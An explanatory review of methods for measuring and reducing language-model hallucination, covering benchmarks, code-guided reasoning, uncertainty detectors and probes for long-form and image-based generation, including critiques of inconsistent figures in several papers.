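# Extending hallucination mitigation from text reasoning to open-ended and multimodal generation

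## What changes when answers grow longer and inputs include images

Language models are programs that produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Some of that text reads like fact but is untrue, which researchers call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe it as the output of overconfident, plausible falsehoods. The word also covers statements that aren't supported by the document or picture the model was given to work from.

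Researchers often test methods for reducing hallucination on short text questions with one correct answer. People also use language models to write biographies and reports and to describe photographs. These tasks can involve longer answers, image inputs, or both, so gains measured on short questions may not transfer to them.

### What a hallucination contradicts

If a user pastes in a passage that says Google was founded in 2001 and asks for the year, a model that answers 1998 is factually correct but contradicts the passage. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) uses this example to distinguish correctness from consistency with the input. Errors that conflict with facts about the world are usually called factuality errors, and those that conflict with the supplied text, image or instructions are called faithfulness errors. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025)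 illustrates a factuality error with a model that names the wrong city as the capital of Saudi Arabia. In its example of a faithfulness error, a model is given a passage about the harm plastic does to marine life and asked what the harms are, but answers that plastic disrupts recycling in cities.

*A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min et al., 2025) applies the same division between faithfulness and factuality errors to images. Describing apples as peaches is a faithfulness error. The survey counts mistaking the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids as a factuality error, because naming a landmark takes knowledge from outside the picture, though it could equally be classed as a misreading of the picture. *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang et al., 2024) sorts errors about an image by what the model gets wrong: objects that are absent,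 attributes such as colour, and relations such as position.

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses "hallucination" more narrowly, for a mismatch with the evidence the model was supposed to use, and treats truth about the world as a separate matter. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) show that whether an answer counts as a hallucination can depend on the definition. For example, a model might be given a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, be asked where Holmes lives, and reply that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might count that reply as a hallucination, while someone working on general question answering might not. Liu and colleagues therefore want every test to specify what it treats as true, how much of that the model can see, and which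 source takes precedence when two conflict. Without that, they argue, it is hard to tell what a claimed 40% reduction in hallucination measures, or whether to expect it in another context.

### The methods, and why researchers test them on short questions

The methods for reducing hallucination fall into a few families:

- Retrieval adds a search step, which puts relevant documents into the prompt for the model to answer from.
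- Structured reasoning makes the model write out intermediate steps, sometimes as program code, before it answers.
- Decoding changes leave the trained model alone and alter how the system picks each token from the model's probabilities. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) is an example for images.
- Preference training uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the one that judges preferred.
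- Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers and adjusts the model towards the ones that scored well. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) the score depends on a check against retrieved documents.
- Abstention methods get the model to decline when it is likely to be wrong, for instance by rewarding "I don't know" during training, as in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026).

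The families overlap. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* gives full marks for an honest statement of uncertainty, so it also belongs under abstention.

Comparing such methods requires a test that is easy to run and whose results are hard to argue with. SimpleQA, introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen et al., 2024), is one such test. It has 4,326 questions, each with a single answer that nobody should be able to dispute. For example, the question writers could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be right. They had to ask which city or which company. A second person then answered every question independently, and the question stayed in the test only if the two answers matched. A program can mark any response as correct, incorrect or not attempted by comparing it with this agreed answer,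 called the gold answer.

When a question has a gold answer, evaluators can use a wrong response as a proxy for hallucination, because the model had one thing to state and stated something false. The proxy is rough, since a wrong final answer to a mathematics problem may come from a mistake in the working rather than fabrication, but it gets the same score as a made-up date.

Many benchmarks also give no credit for answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular ones and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong, so a guess can only help. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has probability p of being right then expects p − (1−p)·t/(1−t) points, which is above zero only when p exceeds t. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing rarely raises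 the expected score.

Short answers also make it easy to check whether a model's answers agree across repeated runs. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so repeating the prompt should give the same answer. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the answer can differ between runs. Kalai and colleagues asked a model three times for the first author's birthday and got three different wrong dates. When Wei and colleagues asked a model each SimpleQA question 100 times, more frequent answers were more often right. Disagreement between samples is therefore a usable warning sign, and a program can find it in short answers by comparing strings. String comparison doesn't work for sampled biographies, because two of them will hardly ever match word for word, even when they agree on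 every fact.

Wei and colleagues acknowledged that their test left open whether a model that gives factual short answers also writes factual long ones.

### One fact in three settings

Take the date of Albert Einstein's birth, 14 March 1879. Asked for by itself, it is an ideal benchmark item.

In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) start from the observation that a model can correctly give a date from Einstein's life when asked for it alone, yet get it wrong in a longer account of his life. They wrote five factual questions on each of 600 Wikipedia topics and put them to 16 models, first one by one and then combined into a single longer request. Almost all the models did better on the separate questions. Within the combined answers, accuracy fell from 51% for the first fact requested to 30% for the fifth.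 Some of that drop may come from the questions themselves, if question-writers tend to pick the best-known fact first. The models were also small, at 1 to 12 billion parameters, so the percentages are weak evidence about the strongest current systems. The design is more useful than the percentages because it keeps the fact the same and changes only the form of the request.

In the third setting, a user uploads a photograph of Einstein and asks what year this man was born. The model must recognise him before it can recall his birth year. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) separates these steps by asking in two ways, "What year was this actor born?" and "What year was Tom Cruise born?". It first checks that the model recognises the person by offering the right name and three wrong ones. If the model recognises the person but answers correctly only when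 the question includes the name, it had the fact but could not retrieve it from the picture. If it fails both times, it probably lacks the fact.

Recognition seems to be the larger obstacle. In tests of four recent models, Min, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, traced 76.3% of errors to mistaking who or what was in the image, and 84.9% of those errors went away once the question supplied the name. But models still make some errors after they recognize the subject. *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (2024) compares a model's answers from a picture with its answers from a name, using only subjects the model has already identified. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) also excludes misidentified subjects, and compares each image-reading model with the text-only model inside it. Vo and colleagues report that models tend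 to do worse from the picture. They add that studies of the models' internals attribute this to recognition happening so late in the sequence of layers that it blocks the recall of even well-known facts.

### Marking a long answer

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had three systems write short biographies and counted the separate claims in each. The systems averaged between 26 and 41 claims per biography. If a typical biography makes 30 claims, and each has a 95% chance of being right independently of the others, the chance that all 30 are right is 0.95^30, or about 21%.

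| Chance that each claim is right | 1 claim | 10 claims | 30 claims | 100 claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 90% | 35% | 4% | under 0.01% |
| 95% | 95% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |

If a single error fails the whole text, a writer who gets 19 out of 20 claims right will still fail four biographies in five. When each biography contains 100 claims, nearly all of them fail. All-or-nothing marking also doesn't distinguish bad answers from slightly flawed ones. Min and colleagues show two answers, one with two thirds of its facts supported and the other with a tenth, that would both score zero.

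The evidence is mixed on the assumption that errors are independent. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, measured whether errors in GPT-4o's biographies came in runs. Neighbouring claims showed a correlation of only about 0.1, and claims further apart showed almost none. When they planted a false birth date in the opening sentence and let the model continue, the rest of the biography was about as accurate as before. By contrast, ul Islam and colleagues found much stronger runs, with accuracy dropping from 45% to 24% after three errors in a row. But half of their topics came from Wikipedia's most-viewed pages and half from its least-viewed, and a mixture of easy and hard subjects would produce runs even if no error caused another.

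If half the biographies have 99% of their claims right and the other half have 91% right, the average is still 95%, but about 40% of the texts contain no errors. The 21% estimate is therefore probably too low for a varied set of subjects, though most of the texts would still fail if each were marked as a whole.

The standard remedy is to mark the claims one at a time. A program, usually itself a language model, first breaks the answer into short statements that each carry one piece of information. For each statement it looks for evidence, in Wikipedia or through a web search, and then judges whether the evidence supports the statement. *OpenFActScore* (2025) describes the same procedure in two steps, generating the facts and validating them. The score is

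factual precision = supported claims ÷ all claims checked.

The sentence "Einstein, born in Munich in 1879, won the Nobel Prize in Physics" makes three claims, about his place of birth, his year of birth and the prize. Einstein was born in Ulm, so only two of the three claims are supported and factual precision is 67%. Every claim counts equally, regardless of its importance. The extracted statements also have to make sense alone. Zhao and colleagues give the example of "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", which no one can check without knowing which film it refers to. When Wikipedia does not support a statement, their version therefore rewrites it to be self-contained before searching the web.

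Factual precision ignores what an answer leaves out, as Min and colleagues acknowledge. A biography consisting only of "Einstein was a physicist" scores 100%. A fuller assessment also needs to measure coverage, meaning how much of what a good answer should contain is present and correct. Where nobody can list that content, the number of supported claims (the detail level) is a substitute.

A model's factual precision can fall as its answers get longer. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths, precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at around 500. They attribute this to the model using its most reliable facts first and then having to draw on less reliable ones. A method that only shortens answers could therefore raise factual precision without making the model any better at facts.

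### How a model takes in an image

A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images. In the common design described by Bai and colleagues, a pretrained image encoder turns the image into numerical features. A smaller trained component, sometimes just a single linear layer, then converts those features into the form the language model uses for word tokens. The language model processes the converted image and the question together and writes its answer one token at a time, as it would for text alone. Some systems skip the separate encoder, cut the image into patches and convert the raw pixels of each patch directly.

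The part of a multimodal model that writes the text is still a language model, so it strongly favors words that often appear together. Its language prior is what it would predict from the text alone. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from an earlier generation of captioning systems. Given a picture of a plate with broccoli and no fork, a system wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork." A model given only the picture predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while a model given only the preceding words ranked "fork" first.

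A language prior can also produce correct answers. Vo and colleagues replaced each image with a blank white canvas and removed every question that any of their models could still answer.

Rohrbach and colleagues also proposed the measure CHAIR, which counts the objects in a description that are not in the image. It comes in two versions:

CHAIR-i = absent objects mentioned ÷ all objects mentioned

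CHAIR-s = descriptions with at least one absent object ÷ all descriptions

One caption reads "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but the picture has no bench. One of the three objects mentioned is absent, so CHAIR-i, the share of mentioned objects that are absent, is 0.33. CHAIR-s, the share of captions that mention an absent object, is 1. A competing system wrote only that a woman is talking on a cell phone, which scores zero on both measures, where lower is better. For the two captions together, CHAIR-i is 0.2 and CHAIR-s is 0.5. CHAIR covers only the 80 kinds of object that annotators labelled in COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs, so it would miss a wrong colour or an invented lamp post.

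Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, introduced POPE, which replaces the description with yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?". They chose 500 COCO images and wrote six questions for each, three about objects in the image and three about absent ones. The absent objects come from one of three lists: random objects, objects common in the whole collection, or objects that often appear alongside those in the image. The last list is the hardest because the language prior suggests objects that the image does not contain. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* describes the benchmark as now having 27,000 questions and drawing on three image collections.

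Suppose a picture shows a table, a chair and a bowl, and the POPE questions cover these three objects and three absent ones, a fork, an oven and a dog. A model that answers yes to the three real objects and the fork gets five of six questions right, so its accuracy is 83%. Three of its four yeses are correct, so precision is 75%, and it identified every real object, so recall is 100%. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 86%. A model that answers yes to everything gets an accuracy of 50% but an F1 of 67%, and one of the models that Li and colleagues tested answered yes to almost every question.

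### Longer output and richer input

POPE uses image inputs and one-word answers, whereas writing a biography from a text prompt requires getting dozens of claims right without any image. A method that improves POPE scores has been shown to handle images, but its effect on long answers remains unknown. Likewise, better factual precision on biographies does not establish how a method performs when the subject is given as a photograph.

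A model can misidentify what an image shows or get facts about the subject wrong, and either error can occur without the other. For example, a model might be given a photograph of Einstein and asked for a biography. If it mistakes Einstein for Niels Bohr and writes an accurate life of Bohr, the answer would score 100% on a claim-by-claim check against Bohr's Wikipedia page, yet be useless to the user. If it recognises Einstein but invents two degrees and a brother, the image did not cause the errors. Retrieval might well correct the invented degrees, but it would not correct the mistaken identity if the search used the name the model supplied.

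Models can hallucinate much more when they describe an image at greater length. Li and colleagues asked five models for "a short caption" of each image and then for "a brief description" of the same images. Four of the models wrote more in response to the second prompt, and their CHAIR-i scores rose, in one case from 14.8% to 30.2%. The fifth, InstructBLIP, wrote about eight words in response to both prompts, and its score barely changed.

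## Code-guided reasoning tested only on questions with one answer

Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Mitigating Prompt-Induced Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Structured Reasoning* that code-guided reasoning, where the model writes part of its working as program code, raises accuracy above 95% on several text benchmarks. They add that it has yet to be validated for open-ended generation and multimodal inputs.

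### How the method works

Hao and colleagues want to reduce what they call prompt-induced hallucination, where an ambiguous, incomplete or misleading prompt leads the model to a false answer even though the task is well defined. They start from a structured-reasoning system. If its intermediate steps rely only on the model's memory, a mistake in the first can carry through to the last. Their remedy is to consult a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triples such as (Albert Einstein, place of birth, Ulm). The method has three stages:

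1. The model splits the prompt into sub-tasks.
2. Code guides a search of the graph for each sub-task, and the code also goes into the prompt alongside the reasoning in words.
3. The model answers from the intermediate steps that passed the checks.

Hao and colleagues describe these stages in general terms. *Code-on-Graph* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system more concretely. When asked who governed Ohio before 10 January 2011, the system retrieves facts linked to Ohio. The model then writes a short Python program that finds the state's governors and keeps those whose terms began before that date. If the program fails, the model gets the error message and tries again.

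The program filters the long list of governors and dates, so the model does not have to keep track of them. Code does seem to help on questions of this kind. When Ding and colleagues instead pasted up to 500 relevant facts into the prompt, accuracy fell from 88.7% to 84.9% on the WebQSP question set and from 79.1% to 70.5% on CWQ, a harder set.

### Results that do not fit the metric

Hao and colleagues tested their method with GPT-4 and LLaMA 3.3 on five datasets. WebQSP has 4,737 questions, which its makers collected from Google's search suggestions. CWQ builds on WebQSP with questions that combine several facts. Both take their answers from Freebase, a knowledge graph whose last official release was in 2016. GSM8K and MWP contain math word problems. Dr. SPIDER tests whether a model can still turn a question into a database query after changes to the question's wording, the query or the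 data.

The metric is HIT@K, the share of questions for which the correct answer is among the system's top K candidates:

HIT@K = questions with the correct answer in the top K ÷ all questions.

| Dataset | HIT@1 without code | HIT@1 with code | HIT@3 with code | HIT@5 with code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebQSP | 82.36% | 99.33% | 97.38% | 95.28% |
| CWQ | 81.36% | 97.86% | 98.03% | 96.20% |
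| GSM8K | 82.06% | 98.23% | 95.14% | 95.47% |
| MWP | 85.26% | 98.19% | 96.78% | 95.08% |
| Dr. SPIDER | 86.29% | 94.10% | 93.22% | 92.18% |

These numbers can't all be right. An answer ranked first is also in the top three and the top five, so HIT@K cannot fall as K rises, yet on WebQSP it falls twice. The standard WebQSP test set has 1,639 questions. On a set that size, the drop from 99.33% to 95.28% would mean that about 66 correct answers were ranked first but missing from the top five. Hao and colleagues report ten such rows, five with code and five without, and the score falls at least once in nine of them.

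They may have run a separate test for each K, but chance alone would rarely produce a four-point drop over 1,639 questions. Or they may have computed something other than the HIT@K they define, such as the share of the K candidates that are correct, which can fall as K rises.

The Dr. SPIDER results are also inconsistent. HIT@1 with code is 94.10% in the table of improvements but 98.12% in a table of robustness results, while the other four datasets have identical scores in both. The same group's second preprint, *KDCM* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), includes only the lower figure.

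The abstracts of both preprints give an average HIT@1 gain of 15.64 points, which covers the four datasets other than Dr. SPIDER. With Dr. SPIDER included, at the lower figure, the average would be 14.08. The omission matters because Dr. SPIDER deliberately varies how questions are worded, so it most closely matches the problem the method is meant to solve. It also shows the smallest gain, at 7.81 points.

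The size of the gain also depends on the comparison. Without code, the system averages 82.76% on those four datasets, lower than all four competing methods that Hao and colleagues tested. The best of these scored 92.23%, about six points below the system with code.

Even a correctly computed 99.33% on WebQSP would be hard to interpret, because many of the gold answers are wrong. In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) checked 100 WebQSP items and 300 CWQ items by hand, and judged 52% and 49.33% of them correct, respectively. One WebQSP question asks where Andy Murray started playing tennis, and the gold answer is 2005. Another asks who is president of Peru now, and the gold answer is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016.

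A system that misses fewer than one question in a hundred must match nearly all of these flawed answers. Some matches would be legitimate, since a gold answer can be incomplete without being false. A system that searches Freebase could also reproduce outdated answers, because the dataset's makers drew on the same graph. In that case, a high score would show that the system agrees with Freebase, but not that its answers are correct.

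### What HIT@K leaves unmeasured

Suppose a model is asked which country Einstein was born in. It reasons that he was born in Munich and that Munich is in Germany, so the answer is Germany. Germany is the right answer, so it is marked correct, even though Einstein was born in Ulm. If the model were writing a biography, the wrong birthplace would appear in the text.

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *KG2Code*, warn that systems which explore a graph step by step can produce reasoning that sounds plausible but has no support in the graph. They argue that running code on the graph prevents this, because each operation works on facts in the graph. The protection is only partial, because their system mixes Python statements with comments in ordinary language, and the computer runs only the statements, so a false comment would not cause an error. A program that looks up where someone lived instead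 of where they were born would also run normally. Hao and colleagues say their method makes reasoning more verifiable, but their HIT@K scores depend only on the final candidates, so they cannot confirm this.

Like most of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, HIT@K gives no credit for "I don't know". Without code, Hao and colleagues' system missed 17.64% of WebQSP questions at K = 1, so those misses could be invented answers or refusals. At K = 5, a list with one correct answer and four false ones counts as a complete success.

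This could influence how people design such systems. Ding and colleagues treat an empty search result as a failure and have the model rewrite its code. If it keeps failing, the system returns its most recent successful candidate. That is sensible when every question has an answer in the graph. Outside a benchmark, an empty result may be correct, and the system would then replace it with a guess.

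### What would have to change for a biography or an X-ray

Benchmark questions supply the well-structured outside knowledge and the tasks suited to code that the method needs. Hao and colleagues list both needs as limitations. The questions also supply the gold answer and ranked list of candidates that the metric needs.

| What the benchmark supplies | "Write a biography of Einstein" | "Describe this X-ray" |
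| --- | --- | --- |
| A gold answer | Many different texts would be good, so someone has to check the claims and look for omissions | A radiologist's report can serve as a reference, but another correct report may be worded differently or mention other details |
| A ranked list of candidates | Several drafts, each of which may mix true and false claims | Several descriptions, or a list of possible diagnoses, which answers a narrower question |
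| A graph containing the entities | Dates, posts and prizes, but less about motives or influence, and perhaps nothing about an obscure person | General facts about diseases, but nothing about this patient's lungs |
| A task that code can express | Code can fetch facts and put events in order, but it can't easily decide what matters | Code can compare findings once some other component has extracted them from the image |

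Part of the method could work for the biography, since code could retrieve Einstein's dates and prizes for the model to write from. Zhang and colleagues found that having the right facts can help a lot. On a cleaner set of questions they built, GPT-4o's top answer was correct 57.5% of the time from memory and 92.2% of the time when they gave it exactly the facts it needed.

But the model can introduce new errors when it turns facts into prose. For example, the graph may correctly include the facts that Einstein developed the theory of relativity and that he won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The model could then combine them into the false claim that he won the prize for relativity, when it was chiefly for his work on the photoelectric effect. Catching this error would require checking the finished text, but the three stages check only earlier steps.

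The X-ray is harder because the method has nothing to search for until something has interpreted the image. Ding and colleagues assume that the entities in a question are already linked to their entries in the graph, which is often a reasonable simplification for text questions. For a picture, this assumption leaves out the recognition step, where Min, Kim and colleagues found most errors about photographs.

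Code can still be used with images. Ding and colleagues cite ViperGPT, a system that answers visual questions by writing and running Python programs. But these programs depend on the output of image-reading components. If one of those components misses a collapsed lung, the conclusion could be wrong even if every later step is valid.

### A detector tested on images with text-only models

Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2026) do report results for images and long documents in *HalluGuard*. HalluGuard is a detector that scores how likely an answer is to be hallucinated. It can also help reduce errors. When the researchers used it to choose between partial solutions to mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 72.7% to 81.0%.

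For each question, HalluGuard samples ten answers and records how the model represents them internally. From these representations it builds a matrix, K, and calculates

score = det(K) + log σ_max − log κ².

According to Zeng and colleagues, the determinant det(K) reflects how well the model's representations can capture the right answer. The second term, σ_max, is the most a small disturbance can grow in one generation step. The third, κ, is the ratio of the matrix's largest eigenvalue to its smallest, and a high value indicates instability. The score requires access to the model's internals but no gold answer, knowledge graph or code, so it is easier to apply to new tasks than Hao and colleagues' method.

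The main tests use ten text benchmarks. An appendix adds POPE, the yes-or-no test about objects in images, and two sets of long documents. Zeng and colleagues measure performance with AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random hallucinated item a higher score than a random correct one, where 0.5 is chance. On POPE, HalluGuard beats eleven other detectors on every model, with AUCs ranging from 0.743 with GPT-2 to 0.946 with LLaMA2-70B.

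However, none of the six models in the POPE table (GPT-2, OPT-6.7B, Mistral-7B, QwQ-32B and two sizes of LLaMA2) can take an image as input. Zeng and colleagues say they used their models off the shelf, without further fine-tuning, and they don't explain how the models received the images.

They may have replaced each image with a written description, which would turn POPE into a reading test. They may have had the text models score answers written by a separate vision-language model. They may also have attached an image encoder, but that would normally require extra training, which is hard to reconcile with using the models off the shelf.

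The models may instead have received only the questions. "Is there a chair in the image?" would then be the same input for every picture. The correct answer would vary between pictures, but the detector's score would differ only randomly between samples. The detector could beat chance only through patterns in the test, such as some objects being present more often than others. Because we don't know which of these happened, the POPE result should not count as evidence that HalluGuard works on images.

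The appendix results are also unusually regular. With GPT-2 on POPE, ten of the competing detectors have AUCs ranging from 70.08% down to 61.12%, with gaps of 0.93 to 1.09 points between successive scores. The detector Inside comes second on every model in all three appendix tables, whereas the runner-up varies in the main tests. On TruthfulQA, for example, it is Inside with GPT-2 but RACE with Mistral-7B. Real measurements on different models and datasets are rarely this tidy, so the appendix results need replication before anyone relies on them.

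The long-document tests raise a similar question about input. One uses GovReport, a collection of long government reports with summaries, and the other uses NarrativeQA, a set of questions about whole books and film scripts. GPT-2 can process only 1,024 tokens at a time and LLaMA2 4,096, far fewer than a book contains. Zeng and colleagues don't say whether they cut the documents short, split them up or selected passages. If they cut them short, the models worked from short texts.

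NarrativeQA also has short answers, so it tests long input more than long output. GovReport is closer to open-ended generation, but its result depends on how the evaluators decide whether a summary is hallucinated. In their main tests, Zeng and colleagues use two labelling methods, word overlap with a reference text and judgement by another language model. The choice can matter a great deal. On RAGTruth, a benchmark of answers based on retrieved documents, HalluGuard's AUC with QwQ-32B is 0.846 with the first method and 0.718 with the second. They do not say which they used for GovReport.

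## Hallucination detectors moved from short answers to long texts and images

Researchers developed HalluGuard and many other detectors mainly on short answers. They have tried several other detectors on long texts or images, in experiments that are easier to interpret. A system can use a detector's scores to withhold an answer, rewrite it or warn the reader, though the detector alone doesn't make the model more accurate. These remedies depend on reliable scores for the kind of output the system produces.

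### Semantic entropy

Comparing sampled answers as strings would count "Ulm" and "He was born in Ulm" as a disagreement. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, compares meanings instead. A program samples several answers, puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, and computes

semantic entropy = −Σ p log p,

where p is the share of answers in a group and the sum covers all the groups.

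Suppose a model is asked ten times where Einstein was born and answers Ulm seven times, Munich twice and Berlin once. The three groups contribute 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, so the entropy is about 0.80 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, and ten with different meanings would give log 10, or 2.30. Some versions weight each answer by the probability the model assigned to it instead of counting all answers equally.

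The method needs no gold answer and can work well on short questions. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, measured an AUC of 0.91 with Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions from TriviaQA. The AUC would probably be lower on ordinary trivia, because they kept only questions that the model got right in all five attempts or wrong in all five.

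### Why longer answers look uncertain

"He was born in Ulm in 1879" implies "He was born in Ulm", but not the reverse, so the two answers go into different groups even though both are correct. Ten biographies of Einstein will nearly always form ten groups, since each includes details that the others leave out. The entropy is then 2.30 whether all ten are accurate or all ten contain invented details. A detector that gives every biography the same score has an AUC of 0.5.

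The problem appears even in answers much shorter than a biography. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) found a rank correlation of 0.83 between answer length and the number of groups for Llama-3.1-8B on SQuAD, a standard question set. The model's answers averaged only 4.1 words across the paper's five question sets. Length may not be the whole cause, since a hard question could make answers both longer and more varied.

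Nguyen and colleagues compute how similar each answer is to every other instead of sorting answers into groups, so ten answers that nearly agree get a lower score than ten with nothing in common. Their measure outperformed semantic entropy on question answering, summarisation and translation, but they tested it only on single sentences and left paragraphs to future work. With whole biographies, a similarity score might mainly reflect which facts each text included.

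### Scoring one claim at a time

The alternative is to measure uncertainty about one part of a text. Obeso and colleagues adapt semantic entropy to entities (names, dates, places, citations and similar details). They cut the text off just before an entity, have the model continue it ten times, and group the continuations by meaning. For a biography containing "Einstein was born in the city of Ulm", the model continues from "Einstein was born in the city of". If Ulm is the city in all ten continuations, the entropy is 0, even if the rest of the biography might vary.

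This makes the measure usable on long text, but it performs much worse there than on trivia. On LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for detailed factual answers, its AUC with Llama-3.1-8B was 0.72, compared with 0.91 on TriviaQA. Some of the drop may come from the selection of easy cases in TriviaQA. A sentence can also have several true continuations. After "Einstein worked in", a model might continue with Bern, Berlin or Princeton, and the entropy would be high even though all three are correct.

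SelfCheckGPT, another sampling method, leaves the text intact and checks how many other responses support each claim. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation*, sampled 20 further responses to each LongFact prompt from Llama-3-8B. SelfCheckGPT reached a balanced accuracy of 69.1%, which is the average of its accuracy on true claims and on false ones. Guessing gives 50%. A weakness of sampling complete responses is that a true but rarely mentioned detail will get little support from the other responses.

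Researchers disagree about whether a model's token probabilities help detect hallucinations in long text. Qin and colleagues took 223 true and 223 false claims from long answers and found that neither token probability nor token entropy separated them better than chance. Restricting the calculation to tokens in names and other entities didn't help. Obeso and colleagues, also using LongFact, got AUCs of 0.71 to 0.76 from similar measures. One likely reason for the difference is that Qin and colleagues first had the model break its responses into separate claims. They note that a reworded claim's probability depends partly on its wording. Obeso and colleagues instead scored the entity's original tokens where they appeared in the response.

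Asking a model whether a sentence it wrote contains a hallucination also works less well on long text. When Obeso and colleagues tried this with two Llama models, the AUC was 0.81 to 0.89 on TriviaQA but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers.

### Probes trained on long text

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A linear probe is a small classifier that reads this list. Obeso and colleagues attach one about 95% of the way through the model's layers, where it computes

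p = σ(w·h + b).

Here h is the hidden state, w and b are learned weights, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The output p is the estimated probability that the token belongs to a hallucinated entity. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens, since an error may lie in a single token, such as the last two digits of a year. The probe needs no extra samples, so it can score a text while the model is still writing it.

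Training the probe requires long texts with the errors marked. Obeso and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet pick out the entities in each response, search the web for evidence, and label each entity "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". They count the last two labels as hallucinated, so a true detail that the search failed to confirm counts as an error. They also trained a stronger version of the probe with adapters, which are small trainable additions to the probed model's layers.

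The table gives AUCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LongFact: long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench: long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA: short answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH: mathematical reasoning | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes' training data included no HealthBench or MATH responses, so the results on those benchmarks are evidence that the probes work beyond their training set. With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the linear probe led only on long text. It was well ahead on LongFact and HealthBench, but slightly behind semantic entropy on MATH (0.845 against 0.852) and simple token entropy on TriviaQA (0.918 against 0.938).

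An AUC of 0.90 still leaves many errors undetected. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of supported entities, the best probe catches 72% of the hallucinated entities in LongFact answers, and semantic entropy catches 39%. In a text with 80 supported entities and 20 hallucinated ones, the probe would flag about 14 of the hallucinated entities and eight of the supported ones.

Obeso and colleagues also tested whether a detector trained on short answers works on long ones. They trained linear probes for Llama-3.1-8B on either short answers (TriviaQA) or long ones (LongFact), then tested them on both. On short answers, the probes trained on long answers were less than 0.05 AUC behind those trained on short ones. On long answers, the probes trained on short ones were about 0.10 behind, and the gap remained however many short examples they used. If the probes trained on long answers reached about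 0.85, as in the main results, those trained on short ones would score about 0.75. That is no better than the 0.76 scored without any training by perplexity, which measures how improbable the model's words were under its own predictions.

This asymmetry matters because short answers are much easier to label. But length may not fully explain it, since the LongFact labels came from a web search and the TriviaQA labels from an answer key. Probes trained on LongFact could learn the search model's labelling biases, such as marking obscure details as hallucinated, and score higher on the long-text test because its labels share those biases. A fairer comparison would use the same labelling method for both lengths.

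Probes trained on one kind of long text can also lose accuracy on another. A probe that Qin and colleagues trained on claims from biographies had a balanced accuracy of 77.0% on other biographies. A probe trained on LongFact claims reached 71.1% on the same test, slightly less than the 72.3% from asking the untrained model whether each claim was true. Accuracy was higher, at 74.7%, when they instead trained adapters so that the model itself could judge claims. Obeso and colleagues found no such loss on HealthBench, perhaps because their training data was more varied, with about 25,000 responses from five models.

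### From detecting errors to preventing them

Obeso and colleagues used their probe to make a model abstain. The system monitors each token, and if any score passes a threshold, it stops and outputs "I don't know." They tested this on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short questions with undisputed answers. Without the probe, Llama-3.3-70B attempted 76 of every 100 questions and got about 21 right and 55 wrong. With the threshold at 0.5, it attempted 19 and got about 10 right and nine wrong. The probe prevented most of the wrong answers, but also more than half of the right ones.

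The detector was tested on long text, but the mitigation method built on it was tested only on short questions. The same rule would be hard to use for a biography. If each correct entity has a 10% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, a fully accurate biography with 30 entities has only about a 4% chance of reaching the end without one. Highlighting doubtful details or checking them individually would make more sense, but these different methods would need their own tests.

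### How accurate the labels are

The search model that labelled the entities can make mistakes, so Obeso and colleagues audited its work. A person independently checked 50 entities and agreed with the model on 84% of them. With a sample that small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from about 71% to 92%.

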